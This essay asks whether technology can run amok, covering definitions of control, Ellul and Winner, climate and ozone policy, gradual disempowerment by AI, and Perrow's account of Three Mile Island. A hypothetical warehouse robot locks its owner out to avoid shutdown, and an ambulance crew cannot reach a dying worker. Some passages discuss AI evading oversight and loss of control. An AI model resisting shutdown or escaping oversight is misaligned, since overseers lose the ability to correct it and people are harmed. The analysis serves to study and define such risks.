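# Whether technology can run amok: harm that machines cause against everyone's intentions

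## What it means to say that a technology runs amok

A technology runs amok when its own operation causes serious harm that the people responsible for it did not intend and fail to stop in time. People say this of cars, power stations, computer programs and artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers discuss much the same worry as accidents, philosophers as autonomous technology, and AI researchers and governments as "loss of control". These groups seldom share definitions, so people who disagree about whether technology can run amok may be talking about different things.

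### The word, and the will it suggests

The word "amok" comes from Malay. Merriam-Webster's *amok* entry treats "run amok" as a translation of the Malay verb *mengamok* and dates the English noun to 1665, when it meant a murderous frenzy. Visitors to Southeast Asia had reported rampages in which one person, usually a man, attacked everyone in sight until he collapsed or somebody killed him. Grammarphobia (2017), a blog on word history, traces these reports to a travel book of around 1516 by Duarte Barbosa, a Portuguese writer living in India, who described such rampages among the Javanese. By 1689 the English pamphleteer Edmund Hickeringill was using the phrase figuratively.

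"Amok" originally described a person with a motive. William Marsden's Malay dictionary of 1812 includes "attacking with desperate resolution" among its glosses, and the historian Geoffrey Robinson, whom Grammarphobia cites, explains that the attacker had endured an unbearable indignity and lashed out. People began applying the phrase to machines much later, in a weaker sense that implies no motive. Merriam-Webster illustrates it for children with paper "shredded by a copier run amok". People more readily imagine an angry will in a system that writes fluent sentences and carries out plans, but they may be just as wrong to do so as with a copier.

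Officials have found ways to discuss harm by AI without settling whether AI can intend it. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, warned of autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight. He said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm, in a speech quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. California's legislators avoided the question of intent by comparing a model's acts with human crimes. One clause of their 2025 law on large AI developers, which an online archive reprints as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers what a model does without meaningful human oversight if a human who did the same would be committing murder, assault, extortion or theft.

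### Four conditions

A definition that does without a will needs four conditions:

1. The harm is serious.
2. The technology's own operation causes it.
3. None of the technology's designers, owners or operators intended it.
4. Nobody stops it in time, although someone responsible would have done so, had they known what was happening and been able to act.

"Serious" harm has no exact lower limit. The Californian law limits "catastrophic risk" to cases where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars' worth of damage. In this report, one death is enough to count as serious, but a ruined stack of paper is not, so the copier runs amok only figuratively.

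The fourth condition prevents "the technology ran amok" from being used as an excuse for any harm that somebody foresaw and put up with. A factory owner might know that the chimney is poisoning a village but keep the furnace lit because the orders are good. The owner doesn't aim to poison anyone, so the case might meet the third condition. It fails the fourth because the owner could put the furnace out and prefers not to. The furnace is under control, and the problem lies with the person who controls it.

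A technology that meets the four conditions runs amok in the weak sense. In the strong sense, it also works towards an end that people oppose, which means that it changes its behaviour as circumstances change so that it still reaches that end.

### Four cases

Suppose someone packs a car with explosives, parks it in a market and sets a timer. The device causes serious harm by operating, but the bomber intended that harm, so this is misuse rather than a technology running amok. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety makes a similar distinction when it refers to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews earlier risk taxonomies, several of which separate misuse from malfunction, loss of control or "rogue AI".

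The line between misuse and running amok is not always clear. The House of Lords Library briefing points out that people might deliberately design an AI system to be difficult to control, either to harm others or to protect the system from interference. If such a system does the damage its builder wanted, that is still misuse, even if nobody can switch it off. If it goes on to damage things the builder wanted to keep, and the builder cannot stop it either, that further harm meets all four conditions for running amok. The same machine can therefore be misused at first and run amok later. A thief who drives a stolen car into a crowd is also misusing it, because anyone at the controls counts as an operator, lawfully or not.

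A bridge that collapses under evening traffic is a terrible accident, but it has not run amok, because it fails a different condition. Nobody intended the deaths, and everyone responsible would have prevented them. But the harm comes from the bridge ceasing to do its job, which is to stand, and not from a continuing action that someone could interrupt. The collapse is over by the time the engineers learn of it.

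A car whose accelerator sticks can run amok in the weak sense. Suppose the driver lifts a foot off the pedal, but the engine keeps pulling and the car hits a queue at a crossing. The running engine causes serious harm that nobody wanted and that the driver was trying to prevent the whole time. The sense is weak because the car had no aim of reaching the crossing, and nothing in the engine would have steered it back if the driver had managed to turn into a field. If the driver had shifted into neutral soon enough, the car would have caused a fright but no serious harm, so it would not have run amok.

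For the strong sense, imagine a robot that guards a warehouse and operates its locks. Its program ranks every possible action by how long the building will stay guarded. In the morning the owner comes to switch it off. A robot without power guards nothing, so the program ranks locking the door above leaving it open. The owner tries the side entrance and the robot locks that as well; the owner cuts the current to the lock and the robot parks itself against the door. Inside, a night worker is having a heart attack and the ambulance crew cannot get in. The robot's movements differ each time and the outcome stays the same, which is what sets it apart from the car. It has no quarrel with the owner and no wish to live. Staying switched on is merely a means to guarding. (Which tests would show that a real machine has a goal, and does not just look as if it had one, is a harder matter.)

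The idea that a machine can work against its own maker without having a mind is old. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, made this point about programs that play games. As Adam Elkus retells the argument in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), a program can learn to outplay its designer if all the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous criterion scores moves as better or worse, and the program can adjust its moves to score higher. The program does not need conscious thought. Wiener's conditions fit board games much better than they fit a warehouse, so the argument shows that such opposition is possible but gives little indication of how often to expect it.

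### What "autonomous" means

Most people would call the guard robot autonomous, and in one sense it is. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can act for some time without human direction. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) similarly defines autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision or correction. This operational autonomy comes in degrees, and it implies neither a will nor moral responsibility.

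Other people use "autonomous" to mean that a system sets its own goals. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 reserves the word for a system that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention. By that definition the guard robot is not autonomous. It causes trouble because it keeps exactly the goal its owner gave it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) argues against fully autonomous systems, which can develop their own objectives and have no responsible human overseeing them. A ban on such systems would not cover the guard robot.

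Philosophers often use "autonomy" in a still more demanding sense, for persons who determine their own actions, have to justify them and are morally responsible for them. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports no evidence of an AI that is autonomous in this way. Immanuel Kant tied moral agency closely to self-direction, and held that an autonomous agent gives itself the principles on which it acts. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) follows Kant in linking this self-legislation with the ability to define one's own goals. But a program could change its goals by rewriting its own objective, and nobody would hold it morally responsible for what it did.

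Running amok requires operational autonomy at most, and the stuck accelerator hardly has even that. A technology can therefore run amok without having free will, and acting autonomously in this sense does not make a machine blameworthy.

### What "control" means

Controlling a machine can mean setting its aim, being able to correct it, or being able to stop it. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), includes all three when it defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". These kinds of control can fail separately. The owner of the guard robot fully succeeded in setting its aim but then could neither correct nor stop it. The driver could still steer and perhaps brake, but could no longer reduce the engine's power.

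Some definitions are much stricter than this. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A car that hits a wall after nine seconds would not meet this definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in circulation, found them too diverse to yield a common one, and proposed degrees of loss of control instead. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises these as three bands: deviation, which does harm short of national consequences; bounded loss of control, where the damage is severe and difficult but not impossible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. A technology can run amok in any of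 these bands, because the term means that people failed to stop it in time, whether or not they stop it later.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people debate losing control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. Winning a fair lottery is not control either, because nobody can do it reliably, and a plan to travel faster than light does not qualify because the goal is not plausibly attainable. They also distinguish whoever sets a goal from the system that pursues it. For example, a person chooses the temperature, and the thermostat and heater maintain it. In their view, an AI may itself count as a setter of goals if its behaviour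 is sufficiently goal-directed, and they do not require proof that it is conscious.

On this account, staying in control requires four things. One must be able to set goals and replace them. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to handle the disturbances its surroundings produce, a capacity that Chin and colleagues, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of its parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

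This is useful for the condition that nobody stops the harm in time, because it separates the ways stopping can fail. The driver with the stuck accelerator notices the problem and decides what to do at once, but lifting the foot no longer has any effect, and too little road is left to try something else. A heating system that reads the temperature once a year may have enough power but will still fail because it lacks timely information. In the warehouse, the goals differ, because the owner wanted the building guarded until morning and the program sets no end time.

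Chin and colleagues argue that control is also relative to who holds it and at what level. A haulage firm can lose one lorry to a brake failure and still deliver the rest of its parcels. Elkus describes a related complaint from social critics of technology, who say the designer's control is the wrong thing to measure because a machine may do just what its designer wanted and still fail other people whose lives it affects. The definition of running amok follows the narrower view, so a machine that injures the neighbours while its owner is content to let it has not run amok, even if the neighbours want to stop it.

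Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. In their example, fake evidence made by AI swamps the courts. Judges can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, yet no AI has taken charge. If people submitted the fakes on purpose, this is large-scale misuse, and no technology has run amok either. Loss of control in their sense is therefore broader than running amok. Whenever a technology runs amok, someone loses control of something, at least for a while, but people can also lose control when no technology has run amok.

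The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 work Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it, so control over politics or public debate was always a fantasy. Chin and colleagues answer that the recommended alternatives, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, are close to what they mean by control. A delivery company, for example, controls its drivers indirectly, by setting routes and paying bonuses. This answer is persuasive, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that technology has escaped humanity altogether. If indirect steering counts as control, anyone making that claim would have to show that nobody can steer technical development, as well as that nobody commands it.

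### Four claims in one sentence

"Technology can run amok" may therefore make any of four claims, and someone can accept one of them and reject the other three.

- Technical development as a whole follows its own course and not human choice, a thesis that the encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology* connects above all with the French thinker Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner.
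- Some technical systems are so complex that serious accidents will happen in them however carefully people design and run them.
- Some processes, once under way, grow faster than anyone can respond.
- Machines could come to work towards goals that people oppose, and go on doing so while people try to stop them.

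## The claim that technology as a whole is beyond human control

The first of these claims, the thesis of autonomous technology, is the broadest because it concerns technology as a whole rather than any particular machine. According to this thesis, people may choose a particular engine or drug, but their choices together take technology in a direction that nobody chose and nobody can change. It is easy to see how a driver can lose control of a car, but harder to see how a civilisation could lose control of all its tools together, since people invent, pay for and operate every one of them.

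### Ellul's argument

Ellul gave the thesis its purest form in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. His subject is "technique", meaning any method that people have rationally worked out to get results efficiently. This includes filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as looms.

Ellul writes that for most of history techniques changed slowly enough for people to fit them into the rest of their lives, and efficiency was one motive among several. The great sword of sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers came in at least nine forms, because each smith had his own way of working. In the nineteenth century efficiency displaced the other motives. Manufacturers put cast-iron flowers on sewing machines for a while, then gave them up as wasteful. Ellul thinks modern societies treat ideals such as liberty and the rights of man the same way, attaching them to technical arrangements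 and dropping the ideals when they interfere with those arrangements.

Ellul therefore thinks that choosing between methods has become automatic. Once people can measure what two methods achieve, they take the one that achieves more, and anyone who objects on other grounds seems unreasonable. He denies that this is really choosing, since "a machine could effect the same operation".

Techniques also create a need for further techniques. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers use up yarn faster than spinners could make it. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built a power loom. In Ellul's account, large mills required organised production and new methods of selling, financing and transporting goods. Workers crowded into cities, which called for town planning and later for mass entertainment to make city life bearable. Only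 a much stronger state could coordinate all this. Nobody planned the sequence, and each step looked like the obvious answer to the problem before it.

Ellul also argues that people cannot keep the good techniques and drop the bad ones, because techniques depend on each other. Police methods, for example, are closely linked to administration, propaganda and the running of the economy. Condemning one technique on moral grounds achieves little while the others still depend on it.

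Ellul accepts that particular techniques run into barriers and claims autonomy only for the whole ensemble, as *Autonomous Technology* points out, though critics often take him to be saying that nobody ever chooses anything. A traffic jam similarly results from drivers' choices about when to leave home, though none of them chose the jam. Ellul also didn't think the outcome was certain. He warned American readers that events would go as he described "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it unjust and superficial to label him a doomsayer. But his condition weakens the thesis a good deal. If people could change course by asserting themselves, technology is beyond their control only in the sense that they are not controlling it.

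### Winner's three mechanisms

In his 1977 book, Winner takes up Ellul's question but rejects much of his account. He objects that Ellul treats science and technique as the same thing and presents discovery as a tidy accumulation, where historians find conflict and abrupt changes of direction. Winner describes several ordinary ways in which people lose control of technical change, rather than a single self-propelling force.

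In technological drift, unintended consequences accumulate until they remake a way of life. Winner's example comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to their district in the 1960s, for fishing trips. The herders soon saw that snowmobiles let them round up the reindeer in a single operation, and they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people. The reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Families that could not afford the machines and their upkeep sold their animals and quit herding. The Skolts had chosen only faster herding, but their society of near equals very quickly became one of winners and losers.

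This is only partly a case of technology running amok. Winner observes that people could have foreseen and prevented many side effects, such as the rising noise of cities, and that plans for new technology seldom include any attempt to do so. He calls such effects "not not intended". Effects that the people responsible saw coming fail the fourth condition, as the factory owner's smoke does. The Skolts' case is different, because the old herding had gone by the time anyone could see the damage. Winner thinks this is common. He also thinks it undermines the usual remedy of democratic politics, in which the people affected organise to defend their interests, because they often learn that they have an interest to defend only after they have lost.

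The technological imperative arises from what technologies need, not from their unexpected effects. A technology works only under certain conditions, so anyone who wants it has to provide them. Cars need factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. A country that relies on electricity for basic activities has to build enough power stations, and anyone who opposes them seems to be opposing light and heat. Some of these needs are new. Winner remarks that there was no shortage of hearts before surgeons could transplant them. He compares having a technology to having a child, where one decision commits the parents to a long series of others. The comparison also shows that the imperative is limited, because it binds people who want a technology but gives nobody a reason to want one.

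In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. Mars Hill Audio, which reprints part of Winner's account, quotes him on how efficiency, speed and precise measurement become "ends in themselves". In American schools, for example, education began to change to suit the tests that were supposed to measure it. College entrance tests consisted of pencil marks in boxes because a computer could score them, and pupils spent much of their final school years practising for these tests. Their writing seemed to suffer. In Winner's account, a testing official in effect attributed this to the tests, saying teachers were warning that schools would not value writing if the tests did not require it.

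Large organisations deliberately create new needs for their own systems. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a shuttle, asteroid colonies and flights to Mars. According to *Autonomous Technology*, the underlying argument each time was that the team and its equipment should be kept together. Power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis. Churches, armies and charities also look for new purposes when the old ones run out, so this behaviour may not be especially technological. Winner would answer that size and interconnection make technical systems particularly hard to refuse, though he offers this only as a hypothesis. He suggests testing it by calculating how much of the US federal budget goes on needs that systems have created for themselves, but he does not do the calculation.

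Winner disagrees most sharply with Ellul about the state. Ellul and other critics expected technical development to end in rule by one immensely powerful, technically minded government. Winner finds this untenable because, in his own examples, railways, oil companies and utilities control the agencies that are supposed to regulate them. He therefore asks what governs rather than who governs. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* identifies this question as the centre of the book. Winner also sees more scope for repair than Ellul does, and compares technology to Frankenstein's creature, which its maker left unfinished and uncared for.

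### Whether the premises hold

Stripped of its history, the thesis rests on three premises.

1. People adopt the more efficient method whenever one is available, whatever else they value.
2. Each technique requires or makes possible other techniques, so technical development keeps itself going.
3. Moral and political judgement cannot change the direction of development as a whole.

If all three are true, so is the thesis.

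The problem with the first premise is the word "efficient", because a machine's efficiency depends on what people want it to do. In a 1984 article, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker traced how the bicycle got its present shape. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s suited athletic young men, who liked its speed and the chance to show their nerve. Many women and older men thought it was dangerous because it threw people over the handlebars. It was good for sport but bad for transport, so nobody could say how efficient it was until people had settled what a bicycle was for. From 1888, people also disagreed about air-filled tyres. Their maker offered them as a way to stop vibration, but racing cyclists laughed at them until riders using them began to win races. By the late 1890s the low "safety" bicycle with air tyres had won over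 both groups. Pinch and Bijker concluded that social groups shape technologies by deciding which problems a design has to solve.

Winner replied in a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, that such studies explain where a device came from but neglect what it then does to people's lives. He added that they concentrate on the groups that took part in the argument and tend to miss people who had no say. A history of the snowmobile written this way would cover its engineers and buyers in detail but might never mention a Skolt family that lost its herd. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the bicycle that society as a whole chooses its technology. It does not show that the first premise is true, though, because if a few people's choices bind everyone else, the rest have lost control to those few people and not to technology.

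The premise also predicts nothing if its defenders can call whichever method wins the efficient one. Winner quotes an enthusiast who was certain that supersonic airliners would come, followed by "Super SST's", because mankind would never settle for the Boeing 747. Congress had already cut off funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Concorde made its last flight in 2003. A defender can reply that slower aircraft were more efficient all along because they burned less fuel per passenger, but that changes the meaning of "efficient" from speed to fuel economy after the outcome is known.

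The second premise is more plausible in the modest form that the historian Thomas Hughes gave it. Hughes studied electric power networks and argued that society mostly shapes a technical system while the system is young. As the system grows, it comes to involve factories, trained staff, laws and debts, and it begins to shape society more than society shapes it. He called this technological momentum. One of his cases, from 1969, is the German chemical firm BASF, which had learned to make ammonia by combining gases at high pressure. When wartime demand for nitrogen fell, the firm used its engineers and equipment for high-pressure chemistry to make methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s BASF was part of the combine IG Farben and had invested a fortune in synthetic petrol, which cheap imported oil threatened to make worthless. In December 1933 the Nazi government signed a contract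 guaranteeing IG Farben a price for the petrol.

The managers made a decision at every stage, and each one made the next look more like the only sensible option. They did lose freedom, but such a loss can be larger or smaller, and historians can trace its cause. Momentum also makes timing important. It is much easier for a government to steer a technology before the factories and debts exist, but that is also when it knows least about the consequences.

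The political scientist Allan Dafoe has best explained why even well-informed people with time to act may feel they have no choice. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015) he argued that scholars had dismissed determinism too quickly, and proposed competition as the mechanism behind it. Groups that adopt methods which make them richer or stronger in war tend to conquer the others, outsell them or frighten them into copying. A group is free to refuse such a method, but it may not last if it does. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns had few foreign rivals and could let its gunnery stagnate for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rebuilt its army on Western lines within a few decades.

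On this account, the pressure is strongest over long periods and where rivalry is fierce, and it is weak where groups can shelter from one another. Because the pressure comes from how people relate to each other, they can sometimes change it by agreement. Whether the third premise holds is therefore an empirical question.

### Ozone and fossil fuels

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and did not burn, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop by 1996 and developing countries to stop by 2010. Every country has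 ratified the treaty. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances had been phased out, and the ozone layer was expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

Chemical firms had found substitutes, which surely made agreement easier, and Ellul could rightly point out that one technique merely replaced another. But firms had little reason to develop or sell the substitutes, which generally cost more, until governments restricted the originals. The treaty also removed much of the competitive advantage of staying out by limiting trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and a fund paid for poorer countries to convert their factories. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers traced much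 of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell back. This was a working example, on a global scale, of the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that the previous section described from Chin and colleagues.

Fossil fuel emissions, by contrast, have risen. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, five years after the Montreal Protocol and with many of the same diplomats available. The Global Carbon Project estimates that burning fossil fuels and making cement released about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 and more than 37 billion in 2024. All of Winner's mechanisms appear here. Nobody who bought a car in 1920 intended to warm the climate. Power stations, suburbs and steelworks need a constant supply of fuel, and fuel companies have spent heavily on politics to protect demand. Competition between countries has also weakened efforts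 to limit emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries only, the United States never ratified it, and Canada pulled out.

Even so, the evidence shows only that a technology can be hard to reverse. Britain got about two fifths of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024, after governments had taxed carbon and subsidised alternatives. CFCs and fossil fuels differ mostly in how much of the economy depended on them, how good the substitutes were, and whether a country could gain by cheating. None of these conditions is inherent in technology. The third premise is therefore false as a universal claim, but it still serves as a warning about technologies that spread widely before anyone has a substitute or an agreement to limit them.

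### The same dispute about AI

The most developed recent version of the thesis is about AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small steps, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. These institutions have served people tolerably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions depend less on people, and people lose bargaining power. A firm that keeps its staff out of kindness will lose business to competitors that use AI instead.

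*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes one way this could happen. Capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford what they need to live. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single decisive event. Every program might be working as intended, so correcting any one of them would not fix the problem. Much of the remedy would therefore have to come "downstream", in how society absorbs AI and provides for people.

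This is recognisably Ellul's argument, with Dafoe's competition driving the process, and it shares a weakness with Ellul's version. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment, though they differ in many ways, all assume that technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted while people lose power. They therefore take for granted the point in dispute, which is whether anything would interrupt that progress.

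Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect many interruptions to the spread of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a separate species with plans of its own. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from people adopting those products, which can take decades. Safety concerns cause much of the delay. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Such failures make hospitals careful, and regulators even more careful.

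By November 2026 AI had become much more capable, and the position's emphasis had shifted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms anything. They use "technological determinism" for the opposite view, that superintelligence will overcome these limits and reshape society, and they attribute it to many heads of AI companies. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society needs to become much better at withstanding harm.

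History supports the view that bottlenecks slow the spread of technology. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around them. But the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on rapid change. Slow change may even help their case, since people notice and resist sudden losses more readily than small ones. Whether the bottlenecks will last matters more. A bottleneck in a hospital is usually a person, such as the doctor who has to approve a treatment or the manager who wants to see another trial. If hospitals can save money by removing that person, and the law allows it, the bottleneck gradually disappears as the technology spreads. If the law requires a doctor's approval and makes hospitals liable for skipping it, the bottleneck may last as long as voters want it to.

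Neither side therefore accepts the third premise as Ellul's critics usually state it. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new research, which would be pointless if political judgement could not change how technology develops. Kapoor and colleagues want reforms because they doubt that institutions will adapt well if left alone. The two sides disagree about how much time people have and whether those who work inside institutions will keep enough power to use that time.

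## Whether complex systems are bound to have serious accidents

People can sometimes change the course of technical development as a whole, but they may still be unable to prevent disaster in a single power station. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents because of how their parts fit together, however carefully people design and run them. He developed the argument after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

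### Three Mile Island

The station's second reactor heated water under high pressure. The hot water passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve on top opened if the pressure rose too high.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 the pumps for the separate supply stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air system that operated some valves. The turbine shut down, the pressure in the reactor rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. So far the reactor had worked as its designers intended. But the radioactive material in a core keeps giving off heat after shutdown, at first about 6 per cent of what the core produced before, and something has to carry that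 heat away.

Emergency pumps started, but two closed valves kept their water out of the steam generators for eight minutes. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The delay did little damage in itself, though it distracted the operators from a worse problem.

The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds. It stuck open instead, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve.

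Two minutes into the accident, additional emergency pumps automatically began pumping about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor. The operators soon cut this to less than 100 gallons. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that they had no instrument to measure the water level around the core, because engineers had assumed that the vessel would always be full. The operators judged the level from the pressurizer, where it was rising. They had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. But the falling pressure had let the water in the reactor boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer while the core ran short. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core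 would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

There were other signs of a leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (about 140°C), but the operators were used to high readings there because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time. More than 100 alarms went off early on, and the printer recording them fell more than an hour and a half behind. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust told the investigators. After 5 a.m. the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators switched them off to protect them. The water soon fell below the top of the core. At 6:22 somebody closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, though witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was.

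In 1979 the investigators thought that at most a few tons of fuel had melted. An older edition of the NRC's *Backgrounder* reports that about half the core had. Some of the molten material ran to the bottom of the reactor vessel without seriously damaging it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. The most worrying material was radioactive iodine. The President's Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of it escaped, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling system. Between 2.4 and 13 million curies of noble gases also escaped. The two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, and the NRC reports no detectable effects on health.

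The harm was therefore mostly financial. Officials estimated the loss at a billion dollars or more, even if the owner could repair the plant, which it never did. If a loss of that size is serious, the reactor ran amok in the weak sense, because its own heat did damage that nobody intended, and the people trying to prevent it failed for more than two hours.

### Perrow's argument

Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and operators could have handled any of the four easily if it had come alone. Perrow called this kind of event a system accident, meaning one that arises from the unforeseen interaction of several small failures. As Perrow set out the theory in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators. Designers therefore add backups and alarms. The argument concerns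 the failures that get past these safeguards together:

1. In an interactively complex system, some small failures will combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand.
2. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next with little slack or time to intervene, so the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.
3. Complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot, who are best placed to notice odd combinations of small failures. Tight coupling calls for central command, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. An organisation can hardly work both ways at once.
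4. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will therefore sometimes have system accidents, however hard people try to prevent them.

A complex system, in this sense, has parts that can interact in unexpected ways, not just many parts. An assembly line may have thousands of parts, but a failure in the middle does not interact in surprising ways with one near the end. A chemical plant often uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can turn up in a seemingly unrelated part of the plant. Coupling is separate from complexity, and a system is tightly coupled when there is little chance to recover after something goes wrong. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for a sick lecturer or reverse a bad decision next term. A dam is tightly coupled because engineers may have no way to stop the water, even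 though the dam is simple enough for them to understand how it failed.

Perrow arranged systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

The argument applies only to the top right-hand box, and even there, inevitable accidents can still be rare. An Ohio University *Book Review* quotes Perrow's comparison with dying, which is normal although each of us does it only once.

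Perrow also thought that a different kind of accident, the component failure accident, was far more common. In these accidents, a part breaks or somebody makes a bad mistake, and people could have prevented it. Perrow included the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the explosion at Chernobyl, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable errors. An accident also needs bad luck to become a catastrophe. After Bhopal, which killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly. They were less deadly because the wind, the time of day or the distance from people's homes happened to be different.

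Perrow proposed abandoning some of the most dangerous systems, shrinking others, and redesigning the rest so that their parts interact less and people have more time to react.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The President's Commission found that engineers had identified the danger of misleading readings before the accident at Three Mile Island. This makes it hard to accept as an excuse that, according to Perrow, the designers had not conceived that steam in the cooling system could mislead the operators. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. The consequences were slight because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer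 then warned in an internal memo that at full power the core might well have come out of the water. An engineer at another power company separately sent the manufacturer an analysis of the misleading combination of readings. An NRC official also raised the danger, but nobody passed clear instructions to the people who ran the other plants.

Perrow could reply that the theory requires only that some combinations remain unforeseen. *Accidents, Normal* concedes that people at Three Mile Island had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but adds that one would have happened eventually even if they had. Three Mile Island is then weak evidence for a theory about accidents that happen even when organisations have done everything right, because organisations there had ignored a warning.

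The sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained in 1999 that normal accident theory had "ill-defined concepts" and no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. Sammarco repeats this criticism in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. It is a serious one. Without such criteria, an investigator could call a plant complex because its accident was baffling, and complexity would not explain why the accident happened.

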